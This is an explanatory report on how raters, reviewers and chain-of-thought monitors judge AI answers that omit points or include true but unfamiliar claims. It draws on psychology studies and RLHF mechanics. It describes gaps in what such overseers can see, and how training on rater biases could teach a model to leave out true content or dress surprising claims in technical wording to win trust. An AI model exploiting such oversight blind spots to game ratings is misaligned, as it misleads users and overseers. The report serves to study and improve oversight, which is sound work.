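# How human overseers treat omissions and unfamiliar content in AI reasoning

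## What is being compared, and how human judgement trains a model

Companies that build AI language models depend on people to tell good output from bad. Paid annotators compare answers and pick the better one, professionals check AI drafts before relying on them, and safety researchers read the reasoning a model writes before answering. Other AI models now do some of this work too. In this report, an *overseer* is any person or model that rates, reviews or monitors an AI system's output. Some overseers' judgements only determine whether anyone uses a particular output, while others feed back into training and shape what later models write.

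Overseers can fail to notice that an answer omits a relevant point, and they can mark down a sound point because they do not recognise it. If they penalise unrecognised points more than missing ones, training on their judgement will tend to teach models to leave things out, including true things that most people do not yet know. Whether overseers do this is an open question, partly because researchers have mostly compared missing content with false content, and much less often with content that is true but unfamiliar.

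### A tick bite, answered four ways

Someone finds a tick attached to their leg after a walk and asks an AI system what to do. Four considerations bear on the answer, where a consideration is any relevant fact, reason or step. Three are standard. CDC's *What to Do After a Tick Bite*, a fact sheet from the US public health agency, advises people to pull the tick out promptly with tweezers, clean the bite and their hands, and see a doctor if a rash or fever develops within several weeks.

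A tick bite can make a person allergic to red meat. The condition, alpha-gal syndrome, is an immune reaction to a sugar found in the meat of most mammals. In *A Review of Alpha-Gal Syndrome for the Infectious Diseases Practitioner*, Shishido and Wormser (2025) describe symptoms that begin hours after the meal and range from stomach trouble and hives to anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill.

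A rater may know the three standard points but never have heard of the allergy. Many clinicians haven't either. *Health Care Provider Knowledge Regarding Alpha-gal Syndrome* (Carpenter, Drexler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,500 US primary care clinicians, 42% of whom had never heard of the condition. Of the 865 who had, only 285 picked a tick bite as the cause, so about one in five of all those surveyed knew the fact this answer needs.

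The rater might see any of these:

| Answer | What it contains | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Tweezers, cleaning, watching for rash or fever | It lacks the allergy, which this rater does not know about |
| Trimmed | Tweezers, cleaning | It also lacks the rash-and-fever warning, which this rater does know about |
| Allergy | The three standard points, plus the allergy | Nothing |
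| Petroleum jelly | The three standard points, plus a tip to loosen the tick with petroleum jelly first | The tip is false |

The missing rash-and-fever warning is an *omission*: a relevant consideration that the output leaves out. The line about red meat is an *unfamiliar inclusion*, a consideration in the output that the overseer does not recognise and cannot check from their own knowledge. The petroleum-jelly tip is a *commission error*, a false or unsupported statement. (The CDC warns against it because it may agitate the tick and force infected fluid into the skin.)

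Whether a statement is unfamiliar is a separate question from whether it is false, though the two are easy to confuse because either can give a rater the feeling that something sounds off. Our rater may well have heard the false tip about petroleum jelly from a parent, in which case it will feel much safer than the true sentence about steak. So an experiment in which reviewers catch the petroleum jelly more often than the missing warning doesn't show how they would treat the allergy. Like most existing experiments, it compares omissions with commission errors.

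### Noticing and marking down

The word "penalises" covers two separate steps, because a rater has to notice something about an answer and then decide how much it matters.

Average scores can hide this difference, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 20 out of 100 raters notice that the trimmed answer lacks the warning about rash and fever, and each takes off three points out of ten. Suppose also that 60 out of 100 doubt the line about red meat, and each takes off one point. The average loss is 0.6 points in both cases. Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that raters treat the two answers alike, and would not know what to fix. A checklist would help the raters who forgot about fever but not those who doubt the allergy, who need a source they can look up.

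Psychologists have separated failing to notice a flaw from noticing it and giving it little weight, at least where people judge themselves. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies and then rated how well they had done. The researchers had planted flaws in the studies and varied how many there were. The students' ratings took no account of the flaws they had missed. They were willing to give those flaws weight once they knew about them, and when the researchers pointed them out, the students rated their own skills significantly lower, except for skills tied to their own research.

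Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, found something similar with arguments. Their 1,261 participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and advised on whether it should merge with another school. Some read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Others read only one side's three arguments and the neutral point. Those who read one side thought their information just as adequate as those who read both did, and they were somewhat more confident in their advice (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). Each one-sided article shifted the advice of about a third of its readers towards the side it favoured.

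Half of the one-sided readers then got a second article with the arguments they had missed. About a third changed their original advice, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. Until then, missing those arguments had not made readers feel less well informed. None of them were grading an AI's answer, so applying the result to annotators requires an inference, though a plausible one.

### What an overseer does not know

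The standard answer in the table leaves out the allergy. Our rater has never heard of the allergy, so they cannot notice that it is missing, even by reading more slowly. Dunning calls such things unknown unknowns. He gives the example of a couple who childproof their home for a newborn. They put gates on the stairs and look up what to do about the electrical outlets, but never think of the blind cords that could strangle the baby.

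If the answer does mention the allergy, the rater has a claim to react to, one that they cannot confirm and that sounds like an unfounded rumour. The basic asymmetry is that a model is not penalised for omitting a consideration the overseer does not know about, but may be penalised for including it.

Unfamiliar content does not always arouse suspicion. The readers who changed their minds about the school were persuaded by arguments that were new to them and that they could not check. Those arguments were easy to believe, though, and the meat allergy is not. In *Alpha-Gal Syndrome in the Heartland*, which reports on people in rural Kansas, one person with the allergy complained that "doctors don't believe me when I tell them". This is one frustrated patient's account, so it shows that trained people sometimes dismiss this particular true claim, but not how often.

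Overseers can notice when an answer omits a consideration they already know, such as the rash-and-fever warning, but only by recalling what a good answer contains and checking the text against it. Noticing a false sentence takes less effort because the sentence is there to read. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, make this argument about answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that people and models use for grading. When they planted errors in such keys and asked language models to review them, the models caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, offer the same explanation for AI reviewers of clinical notes, which is that an omission leaves no text to point to.

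Human behaviour can't be inferred directly from that mechanism. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions at about the same rate as objective errors, and they suspect that the imbalance is specific to machine judges. People also miss errors that are on the page. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. All of these comparisons concern omissions and errors of commission, and none includes statements that are true but strange.

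If a source often makes things up, doubting its unfamiliar claims is sensible, and the rater who deducts a point for the meat allergy may be reasoning well from what they know. The test is how often such doubts turn out to be right. A rater who flags every unfamiliar medical claim will have a high *detection rate* (the share of flawed items an overseer flags) for unfamiliar falsehoods, but also a high *false-alarm rate* (the share of sound items flagged by mistake) for unfamiliar truths. This habit did little harm when models' unfamiliar claims were mostly invented, but it does more harm as more of those claims are true.

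### How people's judgements reach a model

The usual way to collect human judgement is to show an annotator two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows typical scales, which run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Before training, developers often reduce this rating to a single bit that records whether A or B won. As Lambert points out, the winner only has to be better than the other answer shown, and both may be wrong.

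The reason for the choice is usually lost. If our rater prefers the standard answer to the one with the allergy because unfamiliar content put them off, the record shows only that the standard answer won.

Comparison does help raters catch what one answer omits if the other includes it. A rater who sees the trimmed answer beside the standard one doesn't have to remember the rash-and-fever warning unaided, because the standard answer contains it. If both answers lack the warning, comparing them won't reveal the omission, and this is likely when the same model wrote both.

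Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a model. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions and collect people's comparisons of its answers. They use these comparisons to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score any answer by predicting how much people will prefer it. Finally, the original model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

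The reward model learns from patterns in what people chose and has no independent access to the truth about ticks. If annotators regularly preferred answers without surprising medical claims, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to questions no annotator saw. The effect on the final model depends on the mathematics of the reward. Lambert notes that annotators' subtler biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers that agree with the user, pass easily into the final model.

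RLHF is now one part of a larger training process. Developers also train models on problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics with a known answer or code that must pass tests. No annotator has to recognise a correct answer during scoring, although a person or model had to write the answer key. Developers also use language models in place of annotators, a practice called *LLM judge*. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI judgements behind the latest models.

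Some overseers check a model's reasoning instead of its final answer. In step labelling, people mark each step of a worked solution as sound or unsound. This format tends to draw more attention to unfamiliar content than to omissions, because a step that relies on an unfamiliar theorem is there to be marked, while a skipped step is caught only if the labeller notices that the next line does not follow.

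People also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, to look for signs of error or bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. It depends on two properties, which *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls *legibility* and *coverage*. Legibility is whether a human can read and follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output.

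A gap in coverage is an omission, and a reader who does not know how to solve the problem may miss it. Poor legibility is different from unfamiliarity. For example, "A tick bite can cause an allergy to beef" is easy to understand, but a reader unfamiliar with this allergy could still find the claim absurd.

### Holding the true value equal

Suppose the raters take two points off the trimmed answer and one point off the answer with the allergy. If the trimmed answer deserved to lose three points, they were too lenient by one. The answer with the allergy deserved to gain something for being more complete, so deducting one point is wrong by more than one. The raters therefore made the larger error on the answer with the allergy, even though they deducted more for the omission.

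A fair test therefore has to compare considerations of equal true value, so that leaving one out harms the user as much as adding the other helps. Then any difference in how far raters stray from the deserved mark comes from the raters. In the tick example, it is hard to tell whether mentioning the allergy is worth more or less than a reminder to watch for fever. Most people with a tick bite will never develop the allergy, but it can be life-threatening, and *Time From Onset to Diagnosis of Alpha-Gal Syndrome* cites an estimate of up to 450,000 people affected in the United States.

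Fox and colleagues had this problem when they graded the facts in clinical notes by importance. Without a written rubric, two leading AI models agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, although the pair of models and the set of items also changed. Experimenters also need to check that an omitted fact is gone, because deleting one sentence may leave it elsewhere in the note. About a third of the facts in these notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed verification.

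Length also confounds the comparison. Removing a point shortens an answer and adding one lengthens it, so annotators who prefer long answers will appear to penalise omissions and favour unfamiliar points, whatever they think of either. Matching the lengths of the answers solves this. Differences in the value of the points are harder to control for, and the cleanest solution is to use the same consideration in both conditions, omitting it for raters who know it and adding it for raters who do not.

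## Why people miss what is absent

Psychologists have run a simpler version of that comparison since 1969, first with pigeons and later with people, using shapes instead of medical facts. Some learners have to discover that a shape's presence matters, and others that the absence of the same shape matters, so the shape itself can't explain any difference between the two groups.

### Learning from a missing triangle

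Newman, Wolff and Hearst published the best-known human version in 1980. In their experiment, as described in Rassin's *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (2023), participants saw cards with four symbols on each, guessed whether each card was "good", learned whether they were right, and tried to work out the rule. For some participants, a card was good if it had a triangle, and for others, if it had none. Participants needed 17.8 cards on average when the clue was the triangle, and 62.9 when the clue was its absence.

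Learners pick up the meaning of something present faster than the meaning of something absent, which is called the *feature-positive effect*. Researchers have also found it in monkeys and honeybees, so it probably doesn't depend on language. One explanation is that learners only have to recognise a symbol that is present, but have to recall what earlier cards contained to identify one that is absent. Another is that any card lacks countless things, most of them irrelevant. These explanations are plausible, but Rassin points out that nobody had tested them.

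Later experiments also found the effect, though not always at that size. *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature* (McCann, Dykeman and colleagues, 1986) reports it in adults when the clue was a pair of matching letters. Richardson and Massel (1982), whose work Rassin summarises, gave both kinds of problem to the same people, who needed 39 trials to learn that the clue was a feature's presence and 59 to learn that it was a feature's absence. The difference disappeared when people learned first that a feature's presence mattered and then that its absence did.

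Rassin's own test produced a much smaller gap. In it, 82 students had to work out which symbol's presence or absence predicted the appearance of a cat. On average, they solved 2.93 of the five problems where the clue was a symbol's presence and 2.52 of the five where it was a symbol's absence. Only 40% of the students did better with presence, while 20% did better with absence and the rest showed no difference. When another 66 students took the test twice, five weeks apart, their two scores correlated only modestly (0.34). A test like this is not reliable enough to sort annotators into those who notice absences and those who don't.

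The layout of the test may be one reason for the small gap. Each problem showed ten arrangements of symbols on one page, with no time limit, so students could compare them. Newman's participants got feedback after each card and had to remember the earlier ones. The two tests differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

Annotators usually differ from these learners because they already know the rule, such as that tick advice should mention fever, and only have to apply it. The experiments are more relevant to a new annotator who is learning from feedback what a good answer looks like. That person would probably learn to reject answers that recommend petroleum jelly well before learning to look for a missing fever warning.

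### The car that won't start

A *fault tree* is an engineering diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each type of cause. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein removed some branches from a fault tree for a car that fails to start, to see whether people would allow for what was missing. Their later paper, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), gives the figures.

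The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 19.5 delays to the starting system, 14.4 to ignition, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems".

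Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Removing the branches did not make those problems any less common, so the 39 delays that belonged to them should have moved to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8 to 46.8. The students put that category at 14.0, so only 6.2 of the 39 delays, or about 16%, had moved there. Nearly all the rest went to the branches still shown. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2.

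The students answered almost exactly as if they had completely forgotten that the missing branches existed. Someone who had forgotten them would divide the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before, assigning 43.2 to the battery and 12.8 to "all other problems."

The researchers also tested a tree with different branches missing, and repeated the original version with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience:

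| Who saw the cut tree | Branches missing | "Other" if they allowed for everything missing | "Other" if they forgot it all | "Other" as they estimated it | Share of missing delays moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1 | 16.7 | 22.7 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 9.7 | 21.5 | 41% |

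Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than that, since they moved two and a half times the share that students did with the same tree. This comparison is rough because it rests on these 16 mechanics and 13 others who saw the full version. Still, the mechanics moved less than half of what they should have. They knew that cars have ignition systems, but the diagram didn't prompt them to use that knowledge.

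A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a cut tree judged the car less likely to fail at all. If readers of advice behave the same way, an answer that lists only some of the risks could leave them unaware of the others and also make the whole situation seem safer.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch of causes more importance when the diagram showed it as two separate branches. In *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, Koehler, Brenner and Tversky describe the same pattern for probability judgements, where spelling out the components of a hypothesis generally makes people think it more likely. Three detailed paragraphs on tweezers might therefore make readers even less likely to notice that an answer lacks a fever warning.

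People in the fault-tree study may have had a decent reason to keep "all other problems" small. The instructions told them that the chart showed the "major" deficiencies that stop a car from starting, although they added that it probably didn't cover everything, and some people may have trusted the word "major". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, call this explanation credibility and consider two others. These are availability, where the missing causes don't come to mind, and ambiguity, where it is unclear which branch a cause belongs to. A rater who trusts a confident list of precautions to include the important ones would need a different remedy from one who simply forgot about fever.

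### Knowing that half the case is missing

The people in the fault-tree study were warned only vaguely that the chart was incomplete. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky made the gap obvious in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996). They gave 137 students short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drug store had a union representative arrested for trespassing when he insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor, and he sued for false arrest.

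Some students read only the plaintiff's arguments and others only the defendant's, then predicted how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The researchers told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. They also kept the arguments predictable and put every relevant fact in the background summary, so a student could have worked out roughly what the other side would argue.

The students didn't allow enough for the missing side. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's case and 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, while people who read both sides predicted 11.3. The one-sided readers were also more confident, although their predictions were either less accurate or no better. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for those who had read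 both. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which is also when the missing side matters most.

In another version, 203 students watched filmed speeches by actors playing the lawyers, and the gap between the two sets of one-sided predictions grew to almost five votes.

These students had noticed the omission, or at least had been told about it several times. They went wrong in working out what the missing arguments would be and how much they would count. In the terms used earlier for raters, they failed at weighing rather than noticing, which suggests that pointing out a gap won't always fix the judgement.

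Gehlbach and colleagues removed the warning, so participants who read only one side of a debate about merging two schools had no indication that half the arguments were missing. These readers found their information adequate, thought themselves just as competent to make the decision as people who had read everything, and expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them. The researchers call this the *illusion of information adequacy*. They ran the experiment twice, with similar results.

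Their main scale covers more than completeness. Participants rated whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and three one-sided arguments can be all of those. But a more direct question gave similar results. When asked how far they still had questions about important details, all the groups averaged around the middle of the scale, whether they had read half the arguments or all of them. If annotators are similar, asking them whether an answer feels complete will reveal little about whether it is complete.

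The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that future research could look at topics people already know a fair amount about. Annotators who grade answers in their own specialism already know the topic, so we can't learn much about them from a scenario about an invented school with a drying water supply.

Consumer researchers Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues call insensitivity to missing product information *omission neglect*. A shopper might form a firm opinion of a camera from its price and zoom without considering that the description omits battery life.

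But a missing attribute can also count against a product. Brenner and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that people fill such gaps with a below-average value, and so rate a partly described option lower than a fully described one. These findings are compatible with omission neglect if people mark a product down only when they notice the gap. Raters might then be quite harsh about missing considerations, but only the ones they spot.

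### What helps people notice

Knowledge helps people notice omissions, even in childhood. In *Sins of Omission* (2014), Gweon and colleagues had children watch a teacher demonstrate a toy. Children who already knew that the toy had other functions noticed when the teacher left them out, and they rated that teacher lower than one who had shown everything a toy could do. These children had recently explored the toy themselves, whereas the mechanics had years of experience but no recent reminder of starter motors. How recently a rater has thought about a consideration may matter as much as whether they know it.

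Seeing the missing material also helps, although it doesn't erase the first impression for everyone. In a study by Gehlbach and colleagues, people who read a one-sided article and then the other side ended up favouring a merger about as often overall as people who had read everything at once. The researchers had expected them to stick to their initial recommendation. The overall result did not support this prediction, although most individual readers did keep their original recommendation.

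Warning people that something may be missing has had mixed results. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) found that the effect shrank when instructions told people the clue might be something absent. But Brenner's students knew they were reading half a case, and the fault-tree instructions said the chart was probably incomplete. People in both experiments still gave too little weight to what was missing.

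A warning that something may be missing probably helps more when it leaves the reader less work. With only a handful of symbols, a reader who knows to look for an absence can check them one by one. But someone who knows only that a lawsuit has another side still has to imagine that side's case, and may not bother.

Brenner and colleagues found that asking people about the side they had not read made their predictions less one-sided. They had 149 students read one side of a legal case and predict the votes, but half first had to say whether the other side's arguments would be weaker or stronger. The question reduced the average difference between predictions from the plaintiff's case and the defendant's case from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the unseen arguments as only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so they had mostly not thought about the other side until asked, rather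 than dismissing it as weak.

### One answer, two answers or a checklist

A rater who sees only the trimmed answer about the tick bite, which covers tweezers and cleaning but omits the fever warning, is in much the same position as the mechanics. The rater knows that fever is a warning sign, but nothing on the page reminds them of it. We can predict from these experiments that many such raters will miss the gap and feel adequately informed, but not how many, because estimating car trouble and grading medical advice are very different tasks.

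Seeing the standard answer alongside would remind the rater of the fever warning, but it would also show every other difference. If only one answer mentions the red-meat allergy, a rater who has never heard of it is more likely to notice the claim and has to decide whether to believe it. Comparing answers may therefore help raters catch omissions they can recognise, but also draw their attention to unfamiliar content.

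We can't tell from these studies whether that attention would lead to a lower mark. They show that people underweight what is absent, but they did not test how people treat a true statement that sounds wrong. Their materials covered topics such as triangles, ignition systems and a dispute over a union visit, none of which would strike a participant as unbelievable.

A checklist helps raters look for what is missing. A rater can easily answer "Does the response include advice on when to see a doctor?" without first having to remember that fever matters. Like Brenner's question about the other side, a checklist makes people consider something they might otherwise skip.

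However, raters with an incomplete checklist might pay less attention to anything that isn't on it. A fault tree is a kind of checklist, and people who worked from one with missing branches put too much weight on the branches they could see. Adding a final item such as "Is anything else missing?" may not do much to prevent this. The first group of students had "all other problems" at the end of their list, and assigned it 14 delays when they should have assigned it about 47.

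It might work better to have raters list what a good answer needs before they read one. Brenner and colleagues similarly suggest that having people produce the missing side's arguments might reduce the bias further, though they did not test this. A rater who knows about fever would probably list it, but the red-meat allergy would appear only if the rater had heard of it.

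## How people judge content they do not recognise

When an answer does mention the red-meat allergy, a rater who has never heard of it has to decide how to judge the claim. People sometimes mark down new ideas and sometimes give them extra credit, so it matters which conditions go with each result. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions using product ideas, grant proposals and school mathematics, rather than true statements that sound wrong.

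### Familiar claims feel truer

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which someone reads and understands something, and people partly use it to judge whether a statement is true. In 1977, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had students rate how likely trivia statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. The students' ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session, whether those statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

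If a rater grew up hearing that petroleum jelly helps remove ticks, familiarity gives that tip an advantage over the claim that tick bites can cause a meat allergy, regardless of the evidence for either.

But favouring familiar claims is different from penalising unfamiliar ones. If one answer has the petroleum-jelly tip and the other has the allergy, a rater may prefer the familiar tip. If the only difference is that one answer includes the allergy and the other omits it, there is no familiar claim to prefer, and even a little credit for the allergy would favour the answer that includes it. To explain why an answer would do better by leaving the allergy out, we need evidence that people mark answers down for unfamiliar content.

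### One correct solution

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, tested whether people actively dislike new ideas but would not admit it. They expected this dislike to appear when people felt uncertain, because people dislike uncertainty and a new idea leaves them unsure whether it will work.

An implicit association test measured the dislike of creative ideas by timing people as they sorted words. In one round, participants pressed one key for creative words ("novel", "inventive") and unpleasant ones ("vomit", "poison"), and another key for practical and pleasant words. In the other round, the pairings were swapped. Someone who sorted faster in the first round is taken to associate creativity with unpleasantness.

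In the first experiment, the researchers made 28 of 73 participants feel uncertain by telling them they might win extra money in a random lottery. Those 28 associated creativity, more than practicality, with unpleasant things, while the others showed the opposite pattern. When the researchers asked directly about creativity and practicality, the two groups gave similar answers, and participants overall rated both about equally positively.

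In the second experiment, half of 140 undergraduates wrote an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half argued that every problem has more than one. They then all rated the creativity of the same idea, a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust its fabric thickness, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. The "one solution" group rated it 5.06 out of 7, compared with 5.76 in the other group.

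This is weaker evidence than the paper's subtitle, *Why People Desire But Reject Creative Ideas*, suggests. Nobody in the experiment rejected anything; participants only rated how creative the shoe was, and someone can find a shoe unoriginal and still want to buy it. The experiment also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the "one solution" essay lowered the ratings or the "more than one" essay raised them. The hidden dislike explained little of the difference between the groups, which shrank by only about an eighth when the researchers adjusted for it statistically.

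Still, the manipulation resembles part of an annotator's job, because a rater who compares responses with a reference answer is working as if there were one correct solution. The reference answer might change how the rater sees an extra line about steak, much as a short essay may change how people see a shoe.

### Marking an unusual method

Teachers regularly grade correct work that differs from what they expected. *Multiple Solutions to Problems in Mathematics Teaching* (Bingolbali, 2011) surveyed about 500 teachers with questionnaires that included pupils' differing solutions to problems. The teachers did not value the different solutions and had difficulty grading them. *The state of South African mathematics education* describes the same problem among South African teachers, citing Bingolbali and later work by Mhlolo. Education authorities in South Africa and elsewhere nevertheless recommend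 teaching several methods.

Suppose a pupil who has been taught long multiplication works out 25 × 16 by repeatedly doubling one number and halving the other: 50 × 8, then 100 × 4, which is 400. If the marking scheme gives points for each line of long multiplication, the teacher has to decide how many points to give these lines. Some teachers might give full marks because the answer is right, and others might deduct the marks for method. Work that is hard to grade could therefore receive generous marks as well as harsh ones.

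These solutions are also easier to judge than the meat allergy example. A teacher who has never seen the doubling method can check it with a minute's arithmetic, but a rater can't work out by reasoning alone whether ticks cause allergies. The pupil's method, though unusual, isn't an unfamiliar inclusion in the strict sense, because the teacher can check it from what they already know. If teachers struggle to judge it, the cause may be limited time or a rigid marking scheme rather than missing knowledge.

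### New to the reviewer or new to everyone

The meat allergy is new to our rater but not to medicine, whereas most studies of novelty concern ideas that are new to everyone. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured both kinds of novelty in the same experiment and found that they had opposite effects.

A US medical school had invited research ideas on hormone-related diseases and received 150 proposals. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, only some of whom worked on these diseases, and randomly assigned each 15 proposals. The scientists scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

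A trained librarian labelled every proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured how far a proposal was from a reviewer's own field by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's publications. They measured how new it was to science by calculating the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database that then held about 21 million articles.

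Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals further from their own work. The difference between the closest and most distant pairings was about 1.1 points. Because the researchers assigned proposals at random, we can be fairly confident that the distance itself caused the difference. The researchers attribute it to experts seeing more of a proposal's flaws.

Proposals that were new to science, however, scored lower. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of the drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel, a little more novelty raised scores.

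This second result is less certain because researchers cannot randomly assign novelty to proposals, and the estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the drop was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the adjusted estimate shows the true relationship, but they acknowledge that very novel projects may be less likely to succeed on average.

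The first result, that reviewers from distant fields were more generous, counts against the idea that unfamiliarity alone lowers ratings. Our rater resembles one of those reviewers. An allergist might rate the answer more harshly, perhaps because it never mentions how rare the condition is.

But the reviewers' task probably made them more generous than a rater would be. They were judging how much good an idea might do, in a process meant to find new ideas, and the proposals came from other researchers. A rater has to decide whether a claim is true, and knows that AI systems sometimes invent things.

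### Proposals and finished papers

Journal editors seem to like novelty more than the grant reviewers did. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) analysed about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

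Most of this preference came from editors. They sent novel manuscripts out for review more often, and later accepted them more often than less novel ones that reviewers had liked equally. The reviewers were roughly neutral overall, although those at physics journals favoured novelty.

Missing data could have exaggerated the result. The researchers usually needed a published version to measure a manuscript's novelty, so they left out about half of the manuscripts rejected by *Cell*, one of the largest journals in the sample. If the most novel of the rejected manuscripts were never published, novel work would look more successful than it was. The researchers think a severe bias is unlikely, because novelty also predicted acceptance in a smaller set of *Cell* manuscripts whose novelty they could measure from the submitted version.

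Wang, Veugelers and Stephan had found earlier, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, that novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals than expected and take longer to gain recognition. They also attract many more citations from other fields, but not from their own. This fits the generosity of the distant grant reviewers, though people cite papers for many reasons besides thinking well of them.

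Teplitskiy and colleagues use a model by Gross and Bergstrom to suggest why grant reviewers and journal editors might treat surprising ideas differently. An idea can only change people's minds if they doubted it beforehand, so the most valuable ideas will often look doubtful at first. Researchers submitting a paper can overcome that doubt with results, which they don't yet have when they apply for a grant. Reviewers could therefore reject surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers without being biased in either case.

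If an AI answer says only "tick bites can make you allergic to red meat", the rater has to take a surprising claim on trust, but if it also links to a medical review, the rater can check the claim. If the model is right, adding the link should reduce the penalty much more for true claims than for false ones, provided raters follow it.

People also seem to accept unfamiliar content more readily when the rest is familiar. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a paper's novelty from its more unusual combinations of references and its conventionality from its typical ones, so a paper could score high on both. Journals accepted the most conventional fifth of papers 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth, and papers that were both novel and conventional generally did best. The answer with the allergy similarly has one surprising line among three standard ones. Raters might accept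 that line more readily than they would in an answer full of surprises, although no one has shown that the pattern found in reference lists also holds for medical advice.

### Unfamiliar content that impresses

People sometimes give credit to content because they can't evaluate it. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate sound and circular explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations of each kind included a phrase about the brain that added nothing to the logic. Unlike experts, people without expertise in neuroscience rated explanations more highly when they included the phrase, and the bad explanations gained the most.

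For the non-experts, a remark about brain circuits was similar to unfamiliar content, and it raised the score. Unlike the meat allergy, which sounds like a rumour, the remark sounds like science.

The same fact can be stated in everyday or technical language. An answer could say that a tick bite can make you allergic to steak, or that it can sensitise the immune system to galactose-alpha-1,3-galactose, a sugar in mammalian meat. A rater who knows nothing about the condition might trust the technical version more, even though it is harder to understand. If so, training on such ratings could teach a model to make its surprising claims sound technical instead of dropping them. The answers would keep the information, but the technical wording would increase raters' trust in false claims as much as in true ones.

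### Too little and too much

Other experiments, from linguistics, directly compare the penalties for saying too little and too much. They test the philosopher Paul Grice's proposal that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) showed 22 people pictures of objects before and after a move, such as an apple going from a towel into a box. The participants then rated a spoken instruction for making that move. If the picture had only one apple, "Put the apple in the box" was enough, and "Put the apple on the towel in the box" included more detail than necessary. With two apples, the short instruction had too little detail, because it could refer to either apple.

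Participants rated instructions that said too little 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the complete version. They were much more tolerant of extra words. In a follow-up experiment, longer instructions scored slightly lower than short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. When 10 other students gave the instructions themselves, they added the unnecessary detail 30% of the time.

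Davies and Katsos (2013), in *Are speakers and listeners 'only moderately Gricean'?*, thought that the rating scale had hidden a dislike of extra words. The scale ran from "incorrect" through "adequate" to "perfect", which could suggest that anything beyond adequate deserved a high mark. They repeated the experiment with 24 students and asked how natural each instruction sounded. In a second experiment, another 24 students rated simpler requests, which might ask for "the closed bag" when there was only one bag.

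| Experiment | Points lost for saying too little | Points lost for saying too much |
|---|---|---|
| Engelhardt and colleagues, original ratings | 1.55 | 0.61 (apple moved to a box) |
| Davies and Katsos, repeat with the "natural" scale | 0.98 | 0.61 |
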